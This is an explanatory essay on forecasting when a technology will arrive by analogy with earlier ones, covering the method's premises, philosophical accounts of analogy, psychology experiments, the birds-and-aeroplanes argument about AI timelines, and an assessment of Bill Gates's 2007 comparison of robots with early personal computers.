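# Judging how far away a new capability is by analogy with earlier technologies

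## What a forecast by analogy claims

Forecasting by analogy means estimating when a new technology will arrive from how long an earlier one took. The forecaster finds the point in the earlier technology's history that most resembles the new one's present state, then counts the years from that point to the earlier technology's arrival. People often do this in conversation without naming it. Someone remarks that personal computers spread within a few years of the hobbyist kits, or that self-driving cars took decades after the first good demonstrations, and the listener infers a similar timeline for the technology under discussion.

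In *A Robot in Every Home*, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates (2007) wrote that robotics was developing much as the computer business had 30 years before. One could turn this comparison into a forecast by reasoning that robots in 2007 were where computers were in 1977, and that since computers reached ordinary homes within a few decades, robots will too. Gates did not make that forecast, and wrote that no one could say when, or whether, the robotics industry would reach critical mass.

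In this forecast, the personal computer is the source case, the earlier technology whose history serves as the guide. The household robot is the target case, the new capability whose arrival the forecaster wants to date. The distance is the gap between the present and the target capability, here a few decades. A milestone is a dated, checkable event in a technology's history, such as a first public demonstration or service in ten cities. "Computers in homes" becomes a milestone only when someone specifies a number, such as half of all American households.

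The forecast also needs to define "robot." Gates quoted the International Federation of Robotics' count of about two million personal robots in use in 2004. Robots had reached the home before he wrote his article if a machine that vacuums the floor counts, but not if the target is a machine that folds the laundry. The article's illustrator drew both machines in the same house.

A demonstration shows that a system can do the task at least once, under conditions its makers chose, as when a laboratory robot folds one shirt on a clear table in front of visitors. Deployment is regular use by paying or ordinary users, outside the makers' control. François Hetman (1977), in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a survey for NATO's aerospace research group, printed a finer scale adapted from the forecaster James Bright. It runs from a capability shown in the laboratory, through a full-scale prototype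 on field trial and a first commercial introduction, to wide adoption measured by units in use or sales. Deployment begins at the commercial introduction. Accompanying the scale is a complaint that people confuse these stages when they talk about the future of a technology. If a forecaster measures from the laboratory result in one case and from the commercial introduction in the other, the analogy will contain an error as long as the gap between those two stages.

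### The five premises

If the source case passed one milestone in year *a* and a later one in year *b*, and the target case passes the earlier milestone in year *c*, the forecast for the later one is *c* + (*b* − *a*). Suppose the source case is home computers, with *a* at 1977, and the target case is robots, with *c* at 2007. Someone who judges that computers had properly arrived in the home by 1997 would forecast 2027 for robots, while someone who chooses 2007 would forecast 2037, so the choice of end point alone moves the forecast by ten years.

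The sum gives a sound forecast if five premises hold:

1. The source case took a known time to get from one milestone to the other.
2. An identifiable bottleneck, meaning the factor that set the pace of progress in that period, accounts for the time it took.
3. The same bottleneck sets the pace in the target case.
4. The target case now stands at the earlier milestone.
5. The forecaster did not pick the source case for the answer it gives.

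That the source case took a known time is a matter of ordinary history, and anyone can check it once the milestones have definitions.

Most of the content is in the two premises about the bottleneck. Steven Schnaars (2009), in *Forecasting the future of technology by analogy*, described the intuition behind the method as the assumption that the more similar two events are, the more similarly they will turn out. But any two technologies are alike in many ways, most of which have no bearing on how fast they develop. Suppose that home computers had to wait for cheap processing power. Their 30 years would then reflect how fast processing power got cheaper, and would carry over to robots only if robots were waiting for the same thing. By Gates's figures, a megahertz of processing power cost more than $7,000 in 1970 and pennies by 2007. Robot makers could buy at the new price from the start, so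 on this supposition robots would avoid much of the computer's delay.

The premise that two technologies share a bottleneck must also mean that the bottleneck eases at about the same rate in both. Money can change that rate. In *Forecasting the Progress of Technology*, an overview for US Air Force planners, Major Joseph Martino (1969) gave the example of the federal decision to put a man on the moon, which changed the resources going into rocketry so much that the earlier pace of progress was no longer a guide.

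Placing the target case at the right milestone is hard because two technologies are seldom at the same level in every respect. Hetman met this problem in a related method, in which the forecaster measures how many years one technology trails another. The leading and following devices rarely show the same level of capability, so the analyst has to interpolate to get a lag. The same problem arises when comparing robots with computers. Gates matched robotics to the computer industry of 1977 because both had few common standards, many start-ups and a lot of hobbyists. A forecaster who compared what the machines could reliably do might have picked a different year.

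The premise about how the forecaster chose the source case concerns the forecaster rather than the technology. Someone who hopes for household robots soon will think of the personal computer, while a doubter will think of the self-driving car, and both can describe the history accurately. The forecaster's motive matters because the shared bottleneck and the matching milestone are judgement calls, and people judge leniently when they like the conclusion. If the other premises were known to be true, the motive would not matter, since a case picked for a bad reason can still be the right one. Survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from technologies that succeeded, can also make this premise false, even when the forecaster has no motive. A machine that never left the laboratory has no later milestone to count to, so forecasters never consider it.

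### Three units of distance

People state the distance to a new capability in years, in units of a performance measure, or as a list of unsolved problems. Gates's article contains material for all three. Its comparison with computers is in years. For performance, it cites the 2004 Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which the best entrant covered 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course. It also lists things that robots still could not do well, such as finding their position relative to the objects in a room, grasping things of varying size and fragility, and telling an open door from a window.

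A remaining distance can't be converted into a remaining time without a rate of progress. The best vehicle in the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, stopped 134.6 miles short of the finish. A forecaster in 2004 had only that one result, and couldn't work out from it whether the remainder would take one year or thirty. Five vehicles finished in 2005.

When there is a rate of improvement, the conversion to years is easy. A measure that must improve by a factor *F*, and improves by a factor *r* each year, needs log *F* / log *r* years. Laser range finders, which robots use to measure distances, fell from about $10,000 to about $2,000 in what Gates called a few years. If that took four years, and a household robot needs the part at $80, the price must fall by another factor of 25. That is two more fivefold cuts, which take eight years at the old pace. All of the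 uncertainty about the date comes from the assumed pace, and at half the old pace the cuts take 16 years.

The choice of measure matters as much. Martino noted that the top speed of new transport aircraft stayed near 550 knots during the 1960s because flying just above the speed of sound was uneconomic. Their productivity, payload multiplied by cruising speed, grew steadily over the same years. A forecaster judging how far away a better aircraft was would have found a usable trend in productivity but almost none in speed. Martino also thought productivity better reflected what a transport aircraft is for.

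The natural unit for reliability is the nine, a tenfold cut in the failure rate. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, one that succeeds 99% of the time has two, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine of every ten failures, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%, although the first step is ten times as large in percentage points. To convert nines to years, the forecaster again needs a rate, here years per nine.

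Lists of unsolved problems are the hardest unit to convert into time. The items have no common size, and work on one may turn up others that nobody had listed, so "problems solved per year" is hardly a rate. But unlike the other units, a list shows what somebody would actually have to do. Engineers usually have such a list but no date. Martino acknowledged that a forecast of performance doesn't show what has to be done, because the forecaster predicts that engineers will have overcome a limit by a certain date, by means not yet known.

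A forecast by analogy assumes that the target case will take as long as the source case did. That time equals the amount of work the source case required divided by the speed of the work, but the forecaster reuses it without measuring either. The forecast is right if dividing work by speed gives the same time for the target case. The target case may involve twice the work done at twice the speed, in which case the forecaster is right by luck, and there is no reason to expect the next forecast made the same way to be right.

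### Analogy among the forecasting methods

Technological forecasting became a discipline after the Second World War, mostly to serve the American military. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* traces its modern form to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 survey for the US Army Air Forces. *Technological Forecasting in Perspective*, a 1966 article in *Management Science*, observed that the label had spread faster than agreement about what it covered. By 1969 Martino treated analogy as one of five separate methods, alongside expert intuition, expert consensus, trend extrapolation and mathematical models of how research turns into technology.

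Martino's main example was *The Railroads and the Space Program*, a volume edited by Bruce Mazlish. Its contributors looked for similarities between the American railroads of the nineteenth century and the space program, and used them to predict how the space program would go. Martino distinguished this from the everyday remark that "we tried something like that once before" because the forecaster deliberately examines both situations in detail to find out how far the similarity extends.

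Martino also counted as analogy fitting a technology to the S-shaped growth curve of a living population, which starts slowly, rises rapidly and then levels off. Hetman found the biological comparisons far-fetched. He argued that they falsely imply that each technology has a life of its own under some internal law of growth. This objection is weaker against historical analogy, where the claim is only that one technology met the same obstacle as another.

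Trend extrapolation is the method most similar to forecasting by analogy. The forecaster plots one measure of performance against the year for successive devices that do the same job, and extends the line. Martino's illustration plots lumens per watt for each new type of lamp. These data come from the target technology's own past, whereas analogy uses the past of a different technology, so analogy is attractive when the target's record is too short to plot. Extrapolation also makes a large assumption, that the conditions behind the trend will continue, but a break in the trend will at least show up in the data.

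The precursor method, a hybrid of the two, uses a pair of trends in which one leads the other. American combat aircraft reached a given top speed before transports did, so a forecaster could predict the future speed of transports from the speeds that combat aircraft had already reached. Martino trusted such forecasts more when the two trends were logically connected, a condition close to a shared bottleneck. The method can forecast no further ahead than the lag between the two technologies.

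Expert polling relies on people's opinions. In its best-known form, the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed for the Air Force, panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for four or five rounds. Martino showed how one experimental panel estimated the date of an event. Three members with dates in the middle kept them, two with earlier dates and two with later ones moved towards the middle, and one with an extreme date kept it without influencing anyone else. He called the pattern typical. It is evidence that panels converge, but not that they converge on the right date. Some of those panellists may well have had an analogy in mind, but they could give a date without mentioning it, whereas a forecaster who argues openly from a source case lets others criticise the reasoning.

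Base-rate forecasting starts from a reference class, a set of past cases treated as alike. The base rate is how often or how fast the outcome occurred across that set. An analogy with a single source case amounts to a reference class of one. Structured analogies, a procedure the National Academies credit to Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, falls between the two. An administrator defines the target case and recruits experts, preferably five or more. The experts list as many source cases as they can, and only then rate how similar each is to the target and match its outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. The administrator derives the forecast by a rule fixed in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the case rated most similar. Most of these steps help keep someone who wants a particular answer from choosing the source case.

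Writers on forecasting methods have never agreed on how to classify analogy. The National Academies classify it as extrapolation because it relies on historical data. Spyros Makridakis's 1995 working paper *Forecasting* treats extending long-term trends and comparing the information revolution with the industrial one as two separate approaches. O'Reilly's *Technology Forecasting Methods*, a textbook chapter, lists five families of technique and says it is unclear which should include analogy. The uncertainty is reasonable, because the number of years comes from the historical record, as in extrapolation, but someone has to judge that this record is the relevant one, and a poll also relies on judgement.

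Herman Kahn, the founder of the Hudson Institute, considered historical examples and simple extrapolation the two most basic ways of studying the future. He thought people who knew history had done better with these methods than people who looked only at the present, though he granted that their simplicity makes them easy to abuse. Martino liked analogy because it removes much of the subjectivity of expert opinion. His reservation was that forecasters often learn how similar the two cases are only when it is too late to be of use.

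## Which similarities bear on the forecast

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, are lit by it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses his argument to show the usual form of reasoning by analogy. Such reasoning starts from similarities between a source and a target, and concludes that a further feature of the source also belongs to the target. In a forecast by analogy, that feature is how many years the earlier technology took, and the forecaster has to decide which similarities are a reason to expect the new capability to take as long.

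### Likenesses between cases and causes within them

Counting similarities, the simplest method, doesn't show which ones bear on a forecast. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable, and textbooks still teach that similarities strengthen an analogy and differences weaken it. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a counterexample. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do. Mill could correctly reply that we know this resemblance is irrelevant, but we don't know that from counting.

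In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out the two cases in adjoining columns. Horizontal relations run across the columns, such as the Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations run down a column, such as whatever connects having a moon with supporting life on Earth. Reid listed plenty of horizontal relations but no vertical ones. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, and she rejected an analogy if the target turned out to lack something essential to the cause. For example, physicists had modelled heat flow on fluid flow, and she thought they had to give up the analogy once they found that the total amount of heat, unlike that of a fluid, does not stay constant.

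In Gates's comparison of robots with computers, the presence of hobbyists in both industries is a horizontal relation. The claim that home computers took 30 years because processing power was expensive would be a vertical one, and only that claim would explain the 30 years. The hobbyists matter to the forecast only if they affected the pace of development.

Hesse's causal condition is too strict for some good analogies. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. His guess was right, though he knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties with attraction to metal points. But Franklin needed only enough support to justify an experiment, which he then proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy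 distinguishes arguments that make an idea worth investigating from arguments that give it some degree of probability. A forecaster who names a date is making the second kind of argument, and must do so before anyone can test it.

Paul Bartha's 2010 account starts from the vertical relations and sets two conditions. The shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the source, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference between the two. The connection can be a cause or a mathematical proof. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so a mathematician might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but only differences that affect a step in the proof about rectangles threaten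 the guess. Similarly, a forecaster comparing robots with home computers would write down why home computers took as long as they did before looking at robots.

Norton (2011) doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. *Analogy*, his draft chapter for a book on inductive inference, contrasts formal approaches with his own "material" one, in which each inference rests on facts about its subject. He calls the fact that supports an analogy the "fact of analogy". In a forecast about robots, this fact might be that makers are waiting for cheaper range finders, whose price is falling about as fast as the price of processing power once did. An engineer could check whether this is true.

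But a forecaster who knows what is holding robots back, how much it must improve and how fast it is improving can work out the date from data on robots alone, without the analogy. The analogy is most useful when there is good reason to think the two cases share a bottleneck but nobody can yet measure how fast it is easing in the target case.

### From likenesses to years

These accounts lead to the working rule that a similarity or difference counts only if it bears on the bottleneck. In the formula log *F* / log *r*, *F* is the improvement needed and *r* is the yearly pace. A similarity supports the forecast if it suggests that *F* and *r* are about the same for the target's bottleneck as they were for the source's, and a difference undermines the forecast if it suggests otherwise.

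Suppose a part in the earlier technology had to improve a hundredfold, which took 20 years at 26% a year. If the new technology needs only a tenfold improvement in that part, it will take ten years at the same pace. If heavier spending also raises the pace to 59% a year, it will take five. A forecast of 20 years based on the earlier technology would then be four times too long, even if the two technologies were alike in every other respect.

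Sometimes a case that is less like the precedent has better prospects. In 1993 Christopher McKay used frozen Antarctic lakes, where microbes live, as an analogy for possible life on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than Mars was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But the case for life is stronger for ancient Mars, because the Antarctic microbes survive despite the cold. Similarly, a new technology that avoids an obstacle that slowed an earlier one is less like the earlier technology but will probably arrive sooner.

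The rule is harder to apply when a technology is waiting for several things at once. If engineers work on them in parallel, the slowest one sets the date:

*T* = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *tₙ*)

where each *t* is the time one requirement takes. The source case's history then gives the length of its slowest item and only an upper limit for the others. A target that shares that item may still have a slower one of its own.

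Joseph Martino drew up a checklist to help forecasters find such items. It has nine dimensions on which to compare two technologies:

- technological: which supporting technologies were available
- economic: what the technology cost and who could pay for it
- managerial: whether anyone could run a project of that size
- political: who had the power to help or obstruct it
- social: how the society was organised
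- cultural: what people valued
- intellectual: what educated opinion thought of it
- religious and ethical: what objections of conscience it met
- ecological: what it did to its surroundings

Most of the nine items on the checklist affect the supply of money, skilled people or permission, so they can change the pace even when the engineering is identical. The checklist is useful because it makes a forecaster consider more than the engineering. But scoring two technologies on all nine items and adding up the results would be a mistake, because the total would again count similarities that don't affect the date. For example, an ethical objection has no bearing on the date if it delays nobody's work.

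Bruce Mazlish's 1965 volume on the railroads and the space program was an early attempt at this kind of thoroughness. Its contributors wrote separate essays on the railroads' economics, engineering, management, politics and effect on the American imagination. They were more interested in how the space program would affect society than in when any new capability would arrive, but they faced the same problem of deciding which similarities were relevant.

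One contributor, the economic historian Robert Fogel, had argued in 1964 that canals and wagons could have done most of the railroads' work, at an extra cost in 1890 of less than 5% of the national product. If Fogel was right, railroads were not what made American growth possible. The vertical relation then does not hold even in the source, so the analogy gives no reason to expect that the space program, as another vast transport project, will make growth possible.

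### What people notice

People seem to find it harder to compare causes than appearances. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. In her theory, being hot is a property of the sun, and attracting a planet is a relation between the sun and the planet. A relation can also connect other relations, as when this attraction and the sun's greater mass together cause the planet to orbit. Two cases have a surface similarity if they share properties, and a structural similarity if they share a connected system of relations.

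If reliability is the bottleneck for self-driving cars, a surgical robot is a better analogy than a delivery robot, even though the delivery robot looks more like a self-driving car, since both have wheels and cameras. A rare failure in a self-driving car or a surgical robot can kill someone, so the makers may have to cut the failure rate a long way before they can sell the machine.

Structure is only a rough guide, however. Gentner's original theory graded analogies by form alone, and the swans and line segments do well by that standard. Surface likeness is also sometimes the best evidence available. For example, potters in Peru today use marks to show ownership, and archaeologists inferred from this what similar marks on ancient Peruvian pots probably meant.

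*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) tested whether people use a structural analogy when they have one. Students had to work out how to destroy a patient's stomach tumour with a ray. At full strength the ray also destroys the healthy tissue it passes through, and at low strength it harms neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would blow up a large force but not a small group, so he sends small groups down all the roads at once.

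When the experimenters told students to try using the story, 76% of 47 students proposed the converging rays, at least in part, compared with 8% of the 50 students who had read no story. The story helped less when its structure matched the students' problem less closely. Another 45 students read a version in which the general had to arrange a parade. Its solution still matched, but its problem was less similar, and 49% of them proposed the rays.

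In a later experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of the 12 found the solution. Three of the 15 who weren't told this also found it, though two of those three gave only part of the solution and said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well. Students found the analogy more easily when they had memorised only the fortress story. Of 37 such students, 43% produced the solution without a hint, and the total rose to 76% after one.

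Forecasters get no hint that a particular earlier technology is relevant. Someone estimating when a surgical robot will be ready may know the history of self-driving cars well and never think of it. Gick and Holyoak cautioned that they had used only one target problem and a few stories, and solving a puzzle differs from estimating a date. Still, if students miss an analogy they memorised minutes earlier, a forecaster can easily miss one learned years before.

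The experiments also showed that having an analogy in mind can steer people away from other ideas. Only 2% of students given the fortress story suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those who had read no story. In another experiment, students had to propose their own plans for the general. Of the 24 who suggested sending groups one after another down a single road, ten went on to suggest spreading the ray treatment out over time, compared with three of the 21 who had not suggested that plan. Spreading out the treatment does not work, because the tumour and the healthy tissue still receive the same amount. The students had carried a plan over to a case where the reason for it no longer applied, although some may not have believed in it, since the instructions asked for every idea.

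Irrelevant similarities can also affect advice. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked students what the United States should do about an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. One version contained incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees escaping in boxcars, while the other contained reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees escaping in small boats. Students who read the boxcar version recommended stronger intervention, even though how the refugees travelled had no bearing on whether intervention would work.

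### Birds and aeroplanes

For a forecaster in 1900 who wanted to know when people would fly, the obvious comparison was with birds. Although birds are not an earlier technology, they showed that something heavier than air could fly, and they could suggest how good a machine would have to be. But the time evolution took to produce them was no guide to how long engineers would need.

The forecaster could have discarded feathers at once, since bats and insects fly without them. Flapping could be discarded too, because buzzards soar with their wings held still and Otto Lilienthal had made many glides on fixed wings in the 1890s. Wings were relevant to whether a machine could fly, but by 1900 people had already built gliders with working wings, so wings were not the main thing delaying a flying machine.

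Power for weight was another matter. In steady level flight the lift equals the weight *W*, and the thrust equals the drag *D*. Power is force times speed, so flying at speed *v* takes power *P* = *Dv*. If *L*/*D* is the ratio of lift to drag, then *D* = *W* / (*L*/*D*), and the power needed for each unit of weight is

*P*/*W* = *v* / (*L*/*D*)

An aircraft that flies at 15 metres per second with a lift-to-drag ratio of 6 needs 2.5 watts per newton, or about 25 watts per kilogram. If the engine is a fifth of the total weight, it must produce about 125 watts per kilogram of engine, and more to cover losses in the propeller. This power requirement is a fact of analogy in Norton's sense because it applies to both birds and aeroplanes, and it includes a quantity that a forecaster could have tracked from year to year.

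Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on forecasting artificial intelligence, *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argued that the power-to-weight ratio of engines determined when powered flight arrived. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected power and weight figures for historical engines, and Kokotajlo plotted their ratios against that of bird muscle. Engines improved over the decades, and powered flight came at about the time they matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo had heard that the Wright brothers succeeded through insight and experiment, and he concluded that these determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade in which it was invented.

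The data are rough. Nanjajjar could not find figures for many engines, most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the bird figure comes from one species. Kokotajlo thought the graph would look much the same if the bird figure were off by a factor of two, which seems fair for an argument about decades.

I find the choice of threshold harder to defend.

Matching bird muscle in power for weight is not a special threshold in the formula. The power an aircraft needs depends on its speed, its lift-to-drag ratio and how much of its weight is engine, and doubling the lift-to-drag ratio would halve the requirement. Kokotajlo guessed that power for weight was the key variable before he saw the figures, which counts in his favour, but he already knew when the aeroplane arrived. A forecaster in 1900 would have had to choose both the variable and the threshold without knowing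 that.

Power was not sufficient either. Samuel Langley's Aerodrome crashed twice in late 1903 with an engine of about 50 horsepower, roughly four times as powerful as the Wrights' and of similar weight. The Wrights, who had spent years working on control, flew nine days after the second crash. This fits Kokotajlo's claim about the decade, but someone forecasting the year, or choosing which team to back, would have needed to look at control as well.

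Kokotajlo's main interest was in differences. People often argue that the brain has some important property, that nobody knows how to build it into a machine, that evolution took a very long time to produce it, and that human-level AI must therefore be far away. He replied that the brain would have such properties whether AI was near or far. A brain ten times larger would need far more energy and would be hard to get through the birth canal, so evolution had reason to find intricate, economical designs even if a larger and simpler one would have worked. In terms of probability, evidence *E* changes the odds that AI is near only through the ratio

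*P*(*E* | near) / *P*(*E* | far)

and if the brain would look equally complicated in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

A difference matters to the forecast only if the property is necessary for the target capability and engineers are unlikely to achieve it soon after meeting the other requirements. Aeroplanes never needed a bird's energy efficiency, so that difference failed the first test. They did need control, but engineers achieved it soon after engines were good enough, so that difference failed the second. Kokotajlo accepted that an argument about how much data machines need to learn might pass both tests, if someone could show that the capability required human-like data efficiency and that larger systems would not provide it.

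Readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that flight evolved separately in birds, bats, insects and pterosaurs, while human-level intelligence evolved once, which may mean that flight is the easier problem. They also questioned his claim that more powerful engines make design easier. He had illustrated this with a simple craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity, but a reader pointed out that a low centre of gravity does not stabilise such a craft, and Kokotajlo conceded the mistake. His general point may still hold, but the example shows how easily someone who concentrates on power can underestimate the importance of control.

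Nuclear fusion is the most damaging comparison for the argument from flight. The sun shows that fusion works, as birds showed that flight does, and physicists have long known that the key variables are temperature, pressure and control of the plasma. Yet they have spent decades on problems that the same argument would have treated as details, and it would have predicted a power station within a few years of good enough magnets. Kokotajlo himself called flight weak evidence and wanted a study of other attempts to build what nature already had, to find out whether flight was typical.

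## Early personal computers as the model for robots

Bill Gates's comparison of robots with early computers is a good test of forecasting by analogy because he gave detailed reasons for it and cited three forecasts with dates, the last of which was 2025.

### The case Gates made

Gates compared the robot industry with the early computer industry part by part. He likened the robot arms on car assembly lines, about one for every ten workers, to the mainframes that large companies ran in the 1970s. Surgical arms, bomb-disposal machines and robot vacuum cleaners were the niche products, and people who built Lego robots were like the members of the first computer clubs. Code written for one robot seldom ran on another, as had once been true of computers, so anyone building a new robot usually had to start from nothing. Meanwhile, laser range finders and other parts were getting cheaper.

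Robotics lacked one ingredient, an equivalent of Microsoft BASIC. In the 1970s that programming language had let a program written for one make of computer run on another, and it was easy enough to bring in many new programmers. In 2004 Gates asked Tandy Trower, a Microsoft veteran, to find out what people in robotics needed, and Trower found that they wanted better tools. He quoted Red Whittaker, who led Carnegie Mellon's team in the DARPA desert race, as saying that the hardware was mostly there and the issue now was the software. Trower's group then built Microsoft Robotics Studio, which Gates hoped would do for robots what BASIC had done for computers.

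Robotics Studio dealt with a real problem in simple robot programs, which read the sensors, work out what to do, command the motors and then start again. If the robot reaches the top of the stairs while the program is still processing older readings, it may drive over the edge. One library in the package made it easier to write programs that do these jobs at the same time. Another ran each job as a separate process, so that one could fail and restart without stopping the robot. This second library also let a home PC do the heavy processing, which Gates expected to make robots cheap.

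Most of these points are what Mary Hesse calls horizontal relations, but the one about BASIC is also a causal claim. It implies that a lack of common software was holding developers back in both cases, and that the industry would grow once somebody supplied that software.

### Three forecasts and their results

Gates gave no date of his own but cited a forecast by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) that people would install another seven million personal robots by 2008. UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), a United Nations press release on the federation's annual survey, split the seven million into domestic robots, such as vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, and entertainment robots, including toys. IFR's *World Robotics 2009* (2009) gave the totals sold by the end of 2008, so subtracting the earlier totals gives sales for the four years to 2008.

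| Millions of robots | Sold to end of 2004 | Forecast for 2005–2008 | Sold to end of 2008 | Implied sales, 2005–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 1.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Entertainment | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Total | 2.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 |

Sales came to about 73% of the forecast, assuming the federation had not revised its 2004 count. The financial crisis explains little of the shortfall, since sales of robot vacuum cleaners rose by almost half in 2008, to about 940,000. The forecast was reasonably accurate for one made four years ahead. But it mostly covered vacuum cleaners and toys, so even a perfect result would have been weak evidence of when a robot could do the housework.

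The South Korean forecast was much less accurate. Gates wrote that the country's Ministry of Information and Communication hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013. That date was fairly ambitious. In April 2006, The New York Times' *In a wired South Korea, robots will feel right at home* reported that the ministry predicted this would happen between 2015 and 2020, and that some wanted to move faster.

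South Korea had about 17 million households. Its shops sold 6,000 cleaning robots in 2004 and an estimated 30,000 in 2005, according to The Monthly Technology & Standards' *청소로봇 세계 첫 국제표준 제정*, a Korean article on standards for the machines. Buyers worldwide had bought 7.2 million personal robots by the end of 2008, and IFR expected them to buy another 11.6 million by the end of 2012. On those figures, South Korean homes would have needed nine out of ten of all these robots to meet the target.

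*로봇역사문화연구 (2)*, by 이 and 신 (Lee and Shin), tells the history of the ministry's project. Its planners thought that price was the obstacle. They wanted networked computers to do much of the processing so that a "national robot" could sell for one to two million won, roughly $1,000 to $2,000, and they expected a market to open at that price. They were also reasoning by analogy, as the ministry had modelled its wider technology strategy on South Korea's success with CDMA mobile phones, in which the government and companies had worked closely together and competition had improved the service.

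In October 2006 the ministry began a three-month trial of robots in places such as kindergartens and Incheon airport. In 2008 a government reorganisation merged the ministry into another and stopped the project before the technology was finished. The next national plan's targets were a place among the top three countries in robotics by 2013 and a domestic market of four trillion won (Kim, 2009, *Korea Looks to Become Robot Powerhouse*).

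The reorganisation makes this an imperfect test of the technology, and politics belongs on Martino's checklist. But no other country had put a robot in every home by 2013 either, including those that did not reorganise their ministries.

Gates took his third forecast from the Japanese Robot Association, which predicted that the personal robot industry would be worth more than $50 billion a year worldwide by 2025, compared with about $5 billion when he wrote. The $5 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the federation's survey. UNECE valued the seven million personal robots expected in 2005–2008 at about $7.4 billion, which is less than $2 billion a year.

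Five billion dollars is closer to the value of all robots made in Japan. The Japan Robot Association's *Summary Report on Technology Strategy* put that value at ¥660 billion in 2000, a peak year. Komatsu (小松), writing for a Japanese science-policy institute in 2003, put it at about ¥500 billion a year since the 1990s, nearly all of it from industrial robots. He put the country's home-robot market at about ¥5 billion. At the exchange rates of the time, Japan's total output was worth between $4 billion and $6 billion, and its home-robot market about $40 million. The $5 billion may therefore have included factory robots.

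How bold the forecast was depends on the baseline. Growing from $5 billion to $50 billion in 18 years takes about 14% a year, while growing from $2 billion takes about 20%. The choice of baseline also makes the 2025 result hard to score, because a total that includes factory arms can pass $50 billion even if few homes have robots.

According to Komatsu, the association expected robots for everyday life to be worth ¥1.5 trillion (about $13 billion) in 2010 and ¥4.1 trillion in 2025. At the prices UNECE assumed, worldwide sales of personal robots averaged about $1.4 billion a year in 2005–2008, when 5.1 million were sold in total. Sales would have had to grow about ninefold to meet the 2010 forecast.

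### What became of Microsoft's robotics group

Trower was more willing than Gates to suggest a date. According to Trimble's *Live from CES*, he said at the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2008 that robotics was where computing had been in 1975, when the Altair 8800 kit came out. Trimble paraphrased him as expecting robots to reach the personal computer stage in about ten years.

In Trower's comparison, robots are 33 years behind computers. The robot counterpart of the 1977 Apple II would then have appeared in 2010, and that of the 1981 IBM PC in 2014. In 2010 the robotics company Willow Garage introduced the PR2, a wheeled, two-armed robot that cost $400,000, and in 2014 Microsoft closed its robotics group.

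Some accounts date the closure earlier. *Robots as domestic servants?*, a look back at Gates's article by the engineering consultancy TTP, puts it in 2012. But in March of that year Microsoft released version 4 of its robotics software, and the announcement, quoted in Adafruit's *Microsoft Robotics Developer Studio 4* (2012), described a robot the team had built to follow people around. Feniello, a member of the team, later wrote in *The Humans Are Dead* (2014) that Microsoft had decided to "kill" the team and that this was Feniello's last day. The first reader comment on the post is dated 22 September 2014. Neowin's *Microsoft layoffs claims Robotics Research team over the weekend* (2014) reproduced a tweet by Feniello from 20 September with the same news, sent during a round of about 18,000 layoffs. Microsoft has since set up another robotics group, which Microsoft Research's *Applied Robotics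 Research* (2022) describes.

The correct date matters for judging how fair the test was. Microsoft released Robotics Studio in late 2006, so it supported the product for nearly eight years, whereas personal computers went from the Altair to the IBM PC in six. The software was not hard to get, either. People had downloaded it 150,000 times by January 2008, and IEEE Spectrum's *Microsoft Shifts Robotics Strategy, Makes Robotics Studio Available Free* (2010) reported that Microsoft had made it free for commercial users as well.

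Robot builders did get a common platform from another company, Willow Garage, which gave away its Robot Operating System (ROS) and let them reuse one another's work. Around 2011, IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Are the Next Revolution, So Why Isn't Anyone Acting Like It?* described ROS's following among hobbyists and university laboratories, and TTP later credited ROS with taking the lead from Microsoft. If the lack of common software had been the bottleneck, useful household robots should have followed within a few years.

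Even if ROS was too difficult for ordinary people, it may still have played the part of BASIC. The first users of BASIC were also hobbyists, and they soon wrote programs that other people wanted, though hobbyists with ROS had a harder job.

### Computers that computed and robots that could not see

An Altair was slow and awkward, but it calculated correctly. Businesses had been using larger computers for years, and IEEE Spectrum pointed out that the personal computer made tools already common in companies available to everyone else. The remaining work was to make computers cheaper, smaller and easier to use. Cheaper chips and a common programming language helped with all three.

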